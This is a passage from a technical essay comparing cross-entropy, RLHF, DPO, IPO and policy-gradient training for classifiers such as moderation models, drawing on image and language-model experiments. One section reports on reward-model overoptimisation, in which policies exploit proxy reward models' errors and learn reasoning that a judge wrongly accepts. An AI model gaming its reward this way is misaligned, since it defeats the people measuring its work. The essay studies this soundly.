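| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| e^(r/β) | 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Reference × e^(r/β) | 0.60 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| Divided by the sum, 3.09 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The penalised objective is 0.56 for this policy, 0.35 for the unchanged reference classifier and 0.40 for a policy that always answers "harassment".

In log form, the formula adds r/β to the reference classifier's scores, and a softmax turns the result back into probabilities. These two steps replace the third stage of RLHF, policy optimisation. β sets how much weight the reference classifier gets relative to the reward model.

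A platform might still want to train a new model on the result, because a reward model that is a large language model may be too slow to run on every post. The platform can compute π* for a few million posts and train a small classifier to reproduce those probabilities. Policy optimisation would do this by minimising KL(π ‖ π*), as the rewritten objective shows. Training with cross-entropy against the same probabilities minimises KL(π* ‖ π) instead. This loss has the same optimum if the classifier is flexible enough, and it is convex in the classifier's scores.

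### With two labels, a comparison is a label

If a reviewer says that "violating" is a better label for a post than "allowed", the reviewer has labelled the post. The comparison carries the same single bit as the label. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to such comparisons is ordinary two-label cross-entropy training, so the second stage of RLHF produces the classifier that supervised training would have produced. (Comparing two posts with each other is a different question and yields different information.)

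Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the Z term cancels. DPO puts what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on it directly. With two labels the loss simplifies to

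−log σ(β[logit π − logit π₀])

where π and π₀ are the two models' probabilities for the chosen label and logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). This is logistic regression with two additions: a fixed offset from the reference model and a scale factor β. With β = 1 and an even reference it is exactly cross-entropy.

With other settings, the policy's probabilities no longer match the reviewers' votes. If 70 per cent of reviewers call a post violating, the loss is lowest when σ(β[logit π − logit π₀]) equals 0.7, and π itself may be far from 0.7. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the optimum for any share α of reviewers:

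odds under π* = odds under π₀ × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

If the reference policy gives both labels equal probability and β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The classifier then assigns a probability of 0.9998 to a label that three in ten reviewers disagree with.

| Share choosing "violating" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
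| 70% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.9998 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.999999 |

The full pipeline with a reward model and a KL penalty has the same optimum as DPO, so it has the same problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". Setting β to 1 fixes the problem only if the reference gives both labels equal probability. If the reference gives "violating" a probability of 0.2 and 70 per cent of annotators choose that label, the optimal probability with β = 1 is 0.37, so the classifier picks the minority label.

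A platform could instead compute σ(β[logit π − logit π₀]), which at the optimum returns 0.7 for any β. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) used DPO-trained models this way to predict which of two texts an AI rater would prefer. Accuracy fell sharply on pairs unlike the training data, such as texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A variant trained on soft labels (shares of votes instead of winners) predicted best on average but did not generate text well, which matters less for a classifier.

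Most training sets have one recorded label per post, and no vote shares. The apparent agreement is then 100 per cent, and the odds at the optimum are infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the policy then overfits however strong the KL penalty is. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method by Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

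(logit π − logit π₀ − 1/(2β))²

IPO's loss has a finite optimum even for a single label. With an even reference and β = 0.1, the probability rises only to σ(5), about 0.993. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains this by treating these losses as classification losses, where IPO corresponds to soft labels of about 0.62 and 0.38 and DPO to labels of 1 and 0. Softening the labels is an old way to restrain an overconfident classifier, and it also works with plain cross-entropy. IPO does not restore calibration, however. With 70 per cent agreement and β = 0.1, its optimum is 0.88 rather than 0.70. Raising β to about 0.24 would correct this, but the optimum for posts with 90 per cent agreement would then be about 0.84.

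### DPO pushes right and wrong answers equally hard

DPO has another weakness as a way to train classifiers. When training starts, π equals π₀, so the bracket in the loss is zero for every post. The chosen label's score therefore moves at a rate of β/2, whether the reference gives that label a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. Cross-entropy moves the score about a thousand times as fast at 0.001 as at 0.999. DPO's loss measures how far the policy has improved on the reference, so the loss on a post can fall a great deal while the policy still misclassifies it.

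With β = 0.1, two posts whose correct labels start at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both begin with a loss of 0.693. If the first probability rises to 0.988 and the second to 0.5, both losses fall to 0.589, even though the model classified the first post correctly from the start and has only reached a tie on the second. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove more generally that the worse the reference model's mistake, the lower the loss must go before the model ranks the two outputs correctly.

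They also used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies. At the point of lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. This may do little harm in a chatbot, since users see only what the model writes. Late in training, the models ordered more pairs correctly while their own replies won fewer comparisons. The failure matters more for a two-label classifier, whose only task is to put the labels in the right order.

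A direct test in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) fits this account. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model sorted hateful posts into categories. Its macro-F1, the average across categories of a score combining precision and recall, was 69.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 68.4 with DPO. A one-point gap on a single model does not show that DPO does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. The paper's explanation is that DPO suits matters of style. A simpler explanation is that pairs built from labels add no information to those labels.

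### What one label implies when there are many

With K possible labels, a recorded label implies K − 1 comparisons, because the true label is preferred to each of the others. It gives no order among the wrong ones. Cross-entropy already uses all of these comparisons. A recorded label is a ranking in which only first place is known, and in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several items, the probability that an item comes first is its softmax probability. Minimising cross-entropy therefore maximises the likelihood of that partial ranking.

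Splitting one reviewer's label into preference pairs adds no evidence, because every pair comes from the same decision. With six possible labels and equal starting scores, the summed Bradley-Terry losses for the five pairs give the true label's score an initial gradient of magnitude 2.5, three times the 0.83 from cross-entropy. The two losses still have the same optimum if the scores can move freely.

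Collecting real comparisons between labels means choosing which pairs to ask reviewers about. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats the options for one input as points in a graph, with a line joining each pair that reviewers compare. If the graph splits into two unconnected pieces, the comparisons can't determine the scores in one piece relative to those in the other. Connecting six labels takes at least five different pairs.

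The choice of which labels to pair also affects how precisely their scores can be compared. Suppose reviewers compare each of five pairs 100 times and the labels are closely matched. Each estimated score difference then has a standard error of about 0.2. If the pairs form a chain, the difference between the labels at its ends combines all five estimates and has a standard error of 0.45. If all five pairs share one central label, the difference between any two of the other labels combines only two estimates and has a standard error of 0.28. Han and colleagues choose pairs by their effect on the final policy, not on the scores alone. In simulations and in DPO training on film reviews and chatbot replies, their designs needed fewer comparisons than common rules of thumb.

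Methods that don't use the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the choice of pairs in another way. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes out IPO for K options, where each option's score is its average chance of beating an opponent, so the score changes with how often each opponent appears. A rule category that reviewers mostly compare with implausible alternatives will score higher than it should.

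Comparisons are also a slow way to find the right label. A reviewer who never errs needs five comparisons to find the best of six labels, while naming it directly takes one answer. Comparisons make sense when reviewers can rank the options but can't settle on one, or when the order of the wrong labels matters.

### When checking is easier than generating

None of this explains why reward models help so much with text. Models trained with a reward model and fresh samples usually beat models trained directly on the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts with the reasons to expect no difference. Processing data cannot add information to it (the data-processing inequality). The reward model gets all its information about human preferences from the comparisons, and samples from the policy contain no new human judgments.

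They then prove that fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it leads to the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and that each stage of training finds its exact optimum. A similar result holds for DPO with a reference model.

In practice, the online route did better when Swamy and colleagues trained language models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the offline version, they ran DPO on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the reward model to rank them. They then ran DPO with the same settings, using the best and worst summaries of each post as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online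 version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

Several explanations fitted the results poorly. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate, as it should have if extra samples simply made optimisation easier. The gain also persisted on a narrow dataset, where it should have disappeared if it came from reward models benefiting from more varied data. Reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar text, but that would not explain why they also predicted held-out comparisons of the familiar kind better than policies did.

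Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn a simple rule for judging summaries but too few to learn directly how to write them. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies. In support of this, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

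This explanation predicts that the online advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested it in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words. With so little to write, generating is nearly as simple as judging. Online training then raised the win rate by only about one point.
- They changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written reference appear in the summary in the same order. Judging now requires knowing the reference for each post, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no gain, although an extra pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models had not hit a ceiling.

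The two-word test changed the length and also used training pairs that GPT-4o wrote and ranked. But online training still improved a DPO-trained model in an earlier test with GPT-4o's rankings and full-length summaries, so the source of the rankings is unlikely to explain the two-word result. All the evidence comes from one task and one family of fairly small models. It supports the explanation but doesn't rule out that the other explanations contribute.

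The implication is stronger for direct classifiers than for two-word summaries. Swamy and colleagues discuss the limiting case of a single action, where a softmax over the scores turns the reward function into the best policy, so learning one should be exactly as hard as learning the other. Judging whether "violating" is the right label for a post is the same task as labelling it, so there is no gap for a reward model to use.

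If the reward depends only on the final label, a reasoning classifier is closer to the ROUGE-L test than to the summariser, even though it writes hundreds of words. A program can check the label on a labelled post by comparing it with the recorded answer. A new post has no recorded answer, so a reward model trained to judge its final label would have to solve the original classification problem. A reward model that judges the reasoning could still have the advantage that Swamy and colleagues describe, because checking that a quoted rule exists and that the post contains the words attributed to it is easier than writing the analysis.

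### Reward-model errors with few outputs to search

Text models can exploit a reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large reward model stand in for people. They called it the gold model, used its judgments to train smaller proxy models, and optimised text policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, the gold score followed

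d(a − b · d), where d = √KL

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from the starting model.

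*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how much optimisation is safe to how much data is available. With M comparisons and a limit D on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, D). D should therefore rise in proportion to log M, since a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation. The experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000 and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, while √M explained only 80.3 per cent. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root.

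Their theory does not carry over to labels, because it gives each response the same quality for every prompt it can answer, which would make "violating" an equally good label for every post. But the role of the KL divergence does carry over, and it shows how little a classifier can move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' largest search took the best of 60,000 responses, which gives a divergence of about 10. For a two-label classifier that starts at 0.5, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, even if the classifier becomes completely certain.

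The more options there are, the more likely it is that the highest score belongs to a wrong option whose reward has been overestimated. Suppose the true label's reward should be 1 higher than every other label's, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. With two labels, it ranks the true one first 92 per cent of the time. This drops to 76 per cent with six labels and 12 per cent with 1,000, because the noise nearly always raises at least one wrong label's score by a large amount. A text policy chooses among vastly more than 1,000 outputs.

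*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that RLHF has a related weakness because the reward model must score responses unlike any in its training data. A classifier's labels are all known in advance, and reviewers can include all of them in the comparisons, so only the posts can be unfamiliar. People who want a forbidden post to stay up search for wordings that the classifier misses, but that problem affects every classifier, however it was trained.

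The policy inherits the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model ranks a wrong label first on 8 per cent of posts, a policy that fully maximises reward will be wrong on exactly those posts. Optimisation does not reveal these errors, because reward rises even as the policy learns them.

A curve like Gao and colleagues' can still appear in the probabilities. Suppose the reference gives both labels equal probability, and the reward model scores the right label 2 points higher on 80 per cent of posts and the wrong label 0.2 points higher on the rest. As β falls, the average probability of the true label climbs from 0.5 to a peak of 0.87 at β ≈ 0.39. It then drops towards 0.80 as the classifier also assigns high probability to the wrong labels on the remaining posts. The more probable label never changes, though, so accuracy is 80 per cent at every β. With two labels and an even reference,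 overoptimisation therefore makes the classifier overconfident without making its decisions worse.

β affects decisions when the reference classifier has useful knowledge of its own. A very high β reproduces the reference's errors, and a very low β reproduces the reward model's. A value in between can beat both if the two models make different mistakes. The platform can find that value by trying several on labelled posts, without retraining.

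### Where a reward model does add something

A label records which answer is right but not how bad the others are. Six rule categories can be ordered in 720 ways, so a full ranking can carry up to 9.5 bits, compared with 2.6 for a label. In the earlier example, giving "threat" half a point raised its probability from 0.03 to 0.09. If each mistake is equally severe on every post, a platform can list the severities in a table and doesn't need a reward model. A learned reward model is useful when severity depends on the post. For example, mistaking harassment for spam may be trivial for one message and serious for another. Reviewers may also find it easier to compare two wrong labels for a given post than to score either one.

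A reward model can also score unlabelled posts, and a classifier can learn from the scores. If the two models have the same design and learned from the same labels, the scores mostly repeat what the classifier would have predicted. Swamy and colleagues' results with extra prompts are consistent with this. The scores can add information if the reward model is larger, was pretrained on more text, or uses an account's history that the fast classifier can't access. That information comes from the reward model, and the unlabelled posts are a way to transfer it. The classifier can learn it by matching the reward model's probabilities, without any policy gradient.

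Judging reasoning is the use of a reward model with the most theoretical support, but it applies only to reasoning classifiers. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models from process reward models, which learn from judgments of each step. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be correct, so it does not capture errors in the reasoning.

A process reward model could reduce how often lucky guesses are rewarded. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of rollouts reasoned properly, and lucky guesses made up 43 per cent of the correct answers. Suppose a rollout is rewarded only if its answer is correct and the process reward model accepts its reasoning. If the model accepts 90 per cent of the proper reasoning and 20 per cent of the reasoning attached to guesses, lucky guesses make up only 14 per cent of rewarded rollouts, and the difference in average reward between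 reasoning and guessing grows from 0.5 to 0.8.

Those acceptance rates hold only at the start of training, because the policy can choose among practically unlimited texts and each guess the judge accepts makes similar texts more likely. The 20 per cent will tend to rise as the policy learns what the judge accepts, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) locates the danger in outputs that the preference data don't cover, and reasoning can drift into that region even when labels can't. Requiring the correct label as well limits the damage on labelled posts, since persuasive reasoning for a wrong label gets no reward, but unlabelled posts have no check other than the judge.

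## Experiments on image classifiers, where the exact loss is available for comparison

Standard image datasets have a label for every image, so researchers can test the theory by training two copies of a network on the same images and withholding the labels from one. That copy samples a label for each image and receives a reward that shows only whether the label is correct, while the other trains on the recorded labels with cross-entropy. Any difference in their results could arise because the reward carries less information than the recorded label, or because the two objectives weight easy and hard images differently. Sampling many labels per image reduces the first effect but not the second.

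This comparison works only for direct classifiers, because a reasoning classifier has no exact loss. These experiments therefore can't show whether learned reasoning is worth having.

### A thousand labels and a random start

Tajwar and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network started from random weights, so the true label's probability p was initially about 0.001. Each run made 20 passes through the data, or about 100,000 updates. They compared cross-entropy with GRPO, their own method MaxRL, and REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline).

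| Objective | Effect of more rollouts per image | Images with the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | uses no rollouts | p near 0 |
| MaxRL | close to cross-entropy from 1,024 rollouts | p near 0 |
| GRPO | improves, but stays below MaxRL and cross-entropy | p near 0.5 |
| REINFORCE | no visible progress at any number | no sizeable gradients |

The last column comes from a check on 1,000 validation images after 1,500 updates. The team drew 131,072 guesses per image for the three sampling methods, enough to make the noise negligible. The results match the earlier formulas. Under REINFORCE, p was still below 0.003 on every image. Cross-entropy achieved a higher average probability of the true label than REINFORCE, although REINFORCE maximises that quantity.

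The use of 1,024 rollouts reflects the number of classes. When all 1,000 labels are equally likely, a group of 1,024 guesses contains the right one 64 per cent of the time; otherwise, MaxRL skips the image. With two equally likely labels, ten guesses would contain the right one 99.9 per cent of the time. Extra guesses require almost no extra computation in a direct classifier, because they can all be drawn from the probabilities given by one forward pass, whereas a reasoning classifier would have to write 1,024 separate answers.

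Tajwar and colleagues point out that REINFORCE may have failed because the model was trained from scratch. On a pretrained language model, REINFORCE did produce usable gradients, though they were still weak on hard inputs. The learning rate matters too. The team tried eight values between 0.001 and 1 and found that 0.1 generally worked well for every objective. At the start, however, REINFORCE would need a learning rate of 100 to match cross-entropy's steps, which would soon be far too high as p rose. The experiment shows that REINFORCE stalls at ordinary learning rates, but a schedule that began very high and then fell might have prevented this.

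### Guessing digits

With ten digits, a random guess is right one time in ten, and the plain policy gradient does learn. The interesting comparison is therefore learning speed.

Lazić and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2021. Their classifier guessed 100,000 MNIST digits, in 100 rounds of 1,000. A small second network, in effect a reward model, learned to predict the reward for a label from right-or-wrong feedback instead of comparisons, and the classifier trained on those predictions. Two versions of the classifier maximised predicted reward by policy gradient, one with a hard limit on the KL divergence and one with a KL penalty. Two others used convex objectives of the kind described earlier, cross-entropy against soft labels with and without a squared-error term.

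When trained with a reward model, the convex objectives learned much faster than the policy gradient and were less sensitive to the setting that limits how far each update can go. If the reward predictions were perfect, the task would be ordinary supervised learning and the soft-label loss would be ordinary cross-entropy.

*Delightful Policy Gradient* does without the second network. Osband trained a small network on batches of 100 digits for 10,000 updates, with 100 repetitions, and multiplied each guess's gradient by

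σ(A · (−log π))

where A is the guess's advantage and π is the probability that the classifier gave it. With a baseline of 0.5, a right guess has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. If the guessed label had a probability of 0.01, the multiplier is 0.91 for a right guess and 0.09 for a wrong one. At a probability of 0.9 the two multipliers are nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. The method therefore keeps most of the gradient from unexpected successes and discards most of it from unexpected failures.

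This closed about half of the gap between the plain policy gradient and cross-entropy. Osband then varied the number of guesses per image to test whether the improvement came only from reduced noise. With more guesses, the plain policy gradient's error rate approached the rate given by its exact gradient but did not improve further. The new method reached that error rate with a single guess per image and a baseline that needs no label. The plain method's remaining weakness must therefore come from how it weights the images.

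The formula may also explain why half the gap remained. With a baseline of zero, the multiplier for a right guess is 1/(1 + p), which is always between a half and one, so it can at most halve the imbalance between two images. For example, an image at p = 0.9 gets 48 times the weight of an image at p = 0.01, compared with 90 times under the plain policy gradient.

A follow-up, *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, estimates the speedup at about a factor of two, measured by the computation needed to reach 5 per cent test error. It also tests a variant that computes gradients for only a small share of the guesses, those with the highest A · (−log π). Osband tried shares from 1 to 100 per cent and tuned the learning rate for each. All of them ended with an error of about 0.5 per cent, including 100 per cent, which is the plain policy gradient. On a task as easy as MNIST, the choice of objective mostly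 affects how long training takes.

### Old guesses and noisy rewards

A deployed classifier usually has to learn from decisions that an older version made. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) simulates this by training on guesses from a copy of the network that was up to 1,000 updates old. At the longest delay, the plain policy gradient had a final error of 90 per cent, no better than chance. Importance weighting, which multiplies each gradient by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, reduced the error to about 8 per cent after 10,000 updates. The paper's own method reached 2 per cent without using the old probabilities.

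One problem with importance weighting is that it shrinks the gradients of the examples the current network has the most to learn from. If the old network gave a correct label a probability of 0.1 and the current one gives it 0.01, the ratio reduces that example's gradient to a tenth of its size.

All three methods used a baseline computed from the true label, which a platform wouldn't have. When Osband set the baseline to zero, the plain policy gradient did about as well as the new method, and importance weighting did worse than both. With a zero baseline, wrong guesses contribute nothing to the gradient, so the plain method amounted to supervised training on the correct guesses.

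A platform could do the same with its log of confirmed decisions, using ordinary training code, if the log were varied enough. In the simulation, the first 1,000 updates used guesses from an untrained network, which presumably covered all ten digits. A mature moderation classifier may never have chosen the right category for some kinds of post, in which case the log would contain no confirmed examples of them to learn from.

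The new method can fail when only some guesses have noisy rewards. When Osband added random noise to the reward for every guess, it and the plain policy gradient deteriorated together. When only guesses of "0" had noisy rewards, the new method did better until the noise's standard deviation reached about 1, the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer, and then collapsed, while the plain method declined gradually. As the classifier learns to avoid guessing "0" for other digits, such guesses become rare, and the new method amplifies an occasional lucky reward for one as if it were an important discovery.

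On a platform, this could happen if the reviewers for one rule category were much less consistent than the rest, but the inconsistency would have to be severe. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and reviewers sometimes approve a wrong label in that category. The standard deviation of the wrong label's reward equals the gap between its average reward and the correct label's only when reviewers approve it half the time.

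### When several labels are acceptable

In the experiments so far, reinforcement learning has been no more accurate than cross-entropy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) instead measured how much a network forgets when it learns something new. They first trained a small network jointly to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothes in the FashionMNIST dataset. They then continued training it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

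For the digit task, the network still output a digit, but any digit of the same parity as the one in the image counted as correct. An image of a 4 therefore had five acceptable labels. The reinforcement-learning version received a reward for any of them. For the supervised version, the team picked an arbitrary distribution over the acceptable labels and drew the training labels from it. Both versions could reach high accuracy on the digits, but the supervised one forgot much more about clothes.

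Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each version moved from the starting network. Suppose that network, shown a 4, assigns probabilities of 0.30 to 4, 0.10 to 8, 0.06 to 6, and 0.02 each to 2 and 0, with the remaining 0.50 on odd digits. The closest policy that always answers with an even digit doubles each even digit's probability, and its KL divergence from the starting network is log 2, or 0.69. If the training labels happen to teach the network to answer "0" for every even digit, the divergence is log 50, or 3.9. A policy gradient tends towards the closer solution because it samples the network's own guesses and reinforces the acceptable ones.

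The KL divergence on the digit task predicted forgetting well. A quadratic curve explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting when the divergence was averaged over the starting network's probabilities, and 93 per cent when it was averaged over the new network's. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34 and 58 per cent. Results for two arbitrary labellings also fell on the same curve.

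The most informative test used only supervised training. The team worked out the labels closest to the starting network's answers and trained on them with cross-entropy. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Another network, trained with supervision on the reinforcement-learning network's outputs, did about as well as that network. So the benefit came from the target that the network learned, which cross-entropy could also reach.

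The original comparison was also uneven, because the reward was given for any correct answer, while the supervised labels specified an arbitrary mixture of correct answers. If the acceptable labels are known, a fairer supervised baseline would be to minimise −log of their total probability, which can be computed exactly without sampling. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient with the network's current probabilities for those labels, rescaled to sum to 1, as the target.

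The policy gradient does not find exactly the closest solution either. In the simple softmax setting from the theory section, each acceptable label's score rises at a rate proportional to its own probability, so the most probable acceptable label increases its lead over the others. This may be why the calculated labels did better.

For a moderation classifier with one right label per post, the explanation predicts no such benefit. Only one policy labels every training post correctly, and training with cross-entropy already leads to it. The benefit could return if a post breaks several rules and the platform accepts any of them as the label, or for a reasoning classifier, since many arguments can lead to the same label.

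### Task scores and larger models as rewards

Some vision tasks have too many possible outputs to compute the expected reward exactly. An object detector, for example, outputs a set of labelled boxes. In *Tuning Computer Vision Models with Task Rewards* (2023), Pinto and colleagues first trained models for detection and similar tasks with the usual likelihood loss, then used a policy gradient to increase a reward based on the task's evaluation metric. Starting from a trained model avoids the stalling seen with REINFORCE on ImageNet.

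Other researchers replaced the known answer with a second model's score. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. To use it as a classifier, one writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each label, measures how similar each phrase's vector is to the image's, and applies a softmax. The same similarity can serve as a reward. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this reward to train simulated agents from short descriptions of the goal, and found that larger CLIP models gave significantly better rewards.

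Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers in *Test-Time Adaptation with CLIP Reward* (2024). *VITA* (2025) describes the approach as reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's parameters at test time, when no labels are available. A larger CLIP model scores the labels that a smaller model predicts, and the smaller model takes three training steps to raise its score. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) used the same reward in a different adaptation method and reported an average accuracy gain of only 0.36 percentage points. According to that paper, the larger model's feedback has an advantage over the usual practice of training the classifier to be more certain of its own predictions.

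That advantage is unsurprising, because the larger CLIP model is a classifier for the same labels, and fully maximising its reward would reproduce its predictions. The method has to run the larger model on the images to get the rewards, so it takes no less compute than using that model directly. The method is worthwhile only if the adapted classifier beats the larger model alone, or a plain average of the two models' probabilities.

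*GRPO-TTA* (2026) continues this line of work with GRPO and a redesigned reward. Methods of this kind often make several altered copies of an image, such as crops, and use the classifier's uncertainty to decide which of its predictions to trust, which does not protect against confident mistakes.

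## Experiments on language models trained both ways

Reinforcement learning might seem better suited to language models than to image classifiers. Pretraining gives a language model a start on most tasks, so it avoids the long plateau in training that an image network with random weights goes through. It can also generate reasoning before its answer, which cross-entropy on the label alone doesn't train it to do.

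### Sorting short texts

Even so, plain reinforcement learning performed worse in the most direct comparison. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on four public datasets: SST-5 (sentences from film reviews, rated on five levels), Amazon (requests to a voice assistant, in 18 categories), Emotion (tweets expressing one of six emotions) and BBC News (articles on five subjects). The reinforcement learning used GRPO with 16 rollouts per text and β = 0.01. Each rollout received a reward of 1 for the right label and another 1 for the right format.

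| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | GTA (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, SST-5 | 11.8 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Amazon | 54.8 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Emotion | 58.8 | 91.4 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, BBC News | 81.5 | 97.7 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SST-5 | 38.4 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Amazon | 19.6 | 91.7 | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Emotion | 41.7 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 93.3 |
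| Llama 3.2 3B, BBC News | 34.3 | 97.4 | 91.3 | 97.5 |

SFT beat GRPO in all 12 combinations of the three models, including Qwen3 4B, and four datasets, by an average of 5.4 points. The gap was widest on Emotion, at 8 to 19 points. This may be because the line between "joy" and "love" in a tweet depends on the annotators' habits, which a model can learn from examples but can't work out by reasoning. A model's accuracy before training may matter too. GRPO fell furthest behind with Llama on every dataset, and Llama started with the lowest accuracy on three of the four. The exception is SST-5, where Qwen2.5 started lowest but had the smallest gap.

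Zeng and colleagues found that switching on the untrained Qwen3 model's reasoning mode raised its accuracy by 2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset. But SFT without reasoning raised the same model's accuracy by 16 to 41 points. GRPO was still behind the hybrid on SST-5 even after a longer run of 10,000 steps, or about ten passes through the data.

### A supervised guess before the reasoning

The hybrid, GTA, takes its name from its three parts: guess, think, answer. The model writes a first guess at the label, then some reasoning, then a final answer that may differ from the guess. Cross-entropy trains the guess, and GRPO trains everything after it:

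total loss = cross-entropy on the guess + GRPO loss on the reasoning and the answer

The guess comes before any reasoning, so training it needs no rollouts, but the final answer still does.

Each loss excludes the other's tokens. Without this masking, if a rollout contained a wrong guess but later corrected it, the reward would apply to the whole text, and GRPO would make the wrong guess more likely.

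The two losses still update the same weights and can push them in opposite directions. At each step, the trainer therefore computes the dot product of the two gradients. The update uses both gradients if the dot product is positive and only GRPO's otherwise. PCGrad, the earlier method that inspired this rule, removes only the conflicting part of a gradient. Zeng and colleagues also replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model from time to time, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes without tying it to its starting point.

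GTA beat SFT in all 12 combinations, but by only 0.6 points on average. The test sets have 1,000 to 2,974 texts, so each score has a standard error of roughly half a point to one point. No single gap is convincing, although all 12 would rarely go in the same direction by chance.

Most of GTA's advantage over GRPO came from the supervised guess. When Zeng and colleagues trained all three parts with GRPO, Qwen2.5 scored 57.4 per cent on SST-5, compared with 58.6 for ordinary GRPO and 61.6 for the full hybrid. They give no test accuracy for the guess alone, so it remains unclear how much the reasoning adds.

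### A win on language-understanding tasks

Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GLUE, a collection of tests of grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and inference, most with two or three labels. The PPO reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The model trained with PPO averaged 84.8 on the official test server, compared with 78.5 for the model trained with SFT.

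Two-fifths of that 6.3-point lead comes from one task, SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. SFT scored 73.8 per cent on the test set, slightly worse than the untrained model's 75.7. On the validation set, however, SFT scored 96.4 per cent and PPO 96.1. The two sets contain the same kind of sentence, so SFT's 23-point drop is more likely due to a fault in the test submission than to a failure to generalise. PPO led by 2.2 points across the validation sets, excluding one task that the paper's average also omits.

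That smaller lead looks real, because the 95 per cent intervals for PPO and SFT don't overlap on the tasks of spotting duplicate questions, rating how similar two sentences are and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Reasoning can't explain much of the lead, since the answers were only 12 to 32 tokens long.

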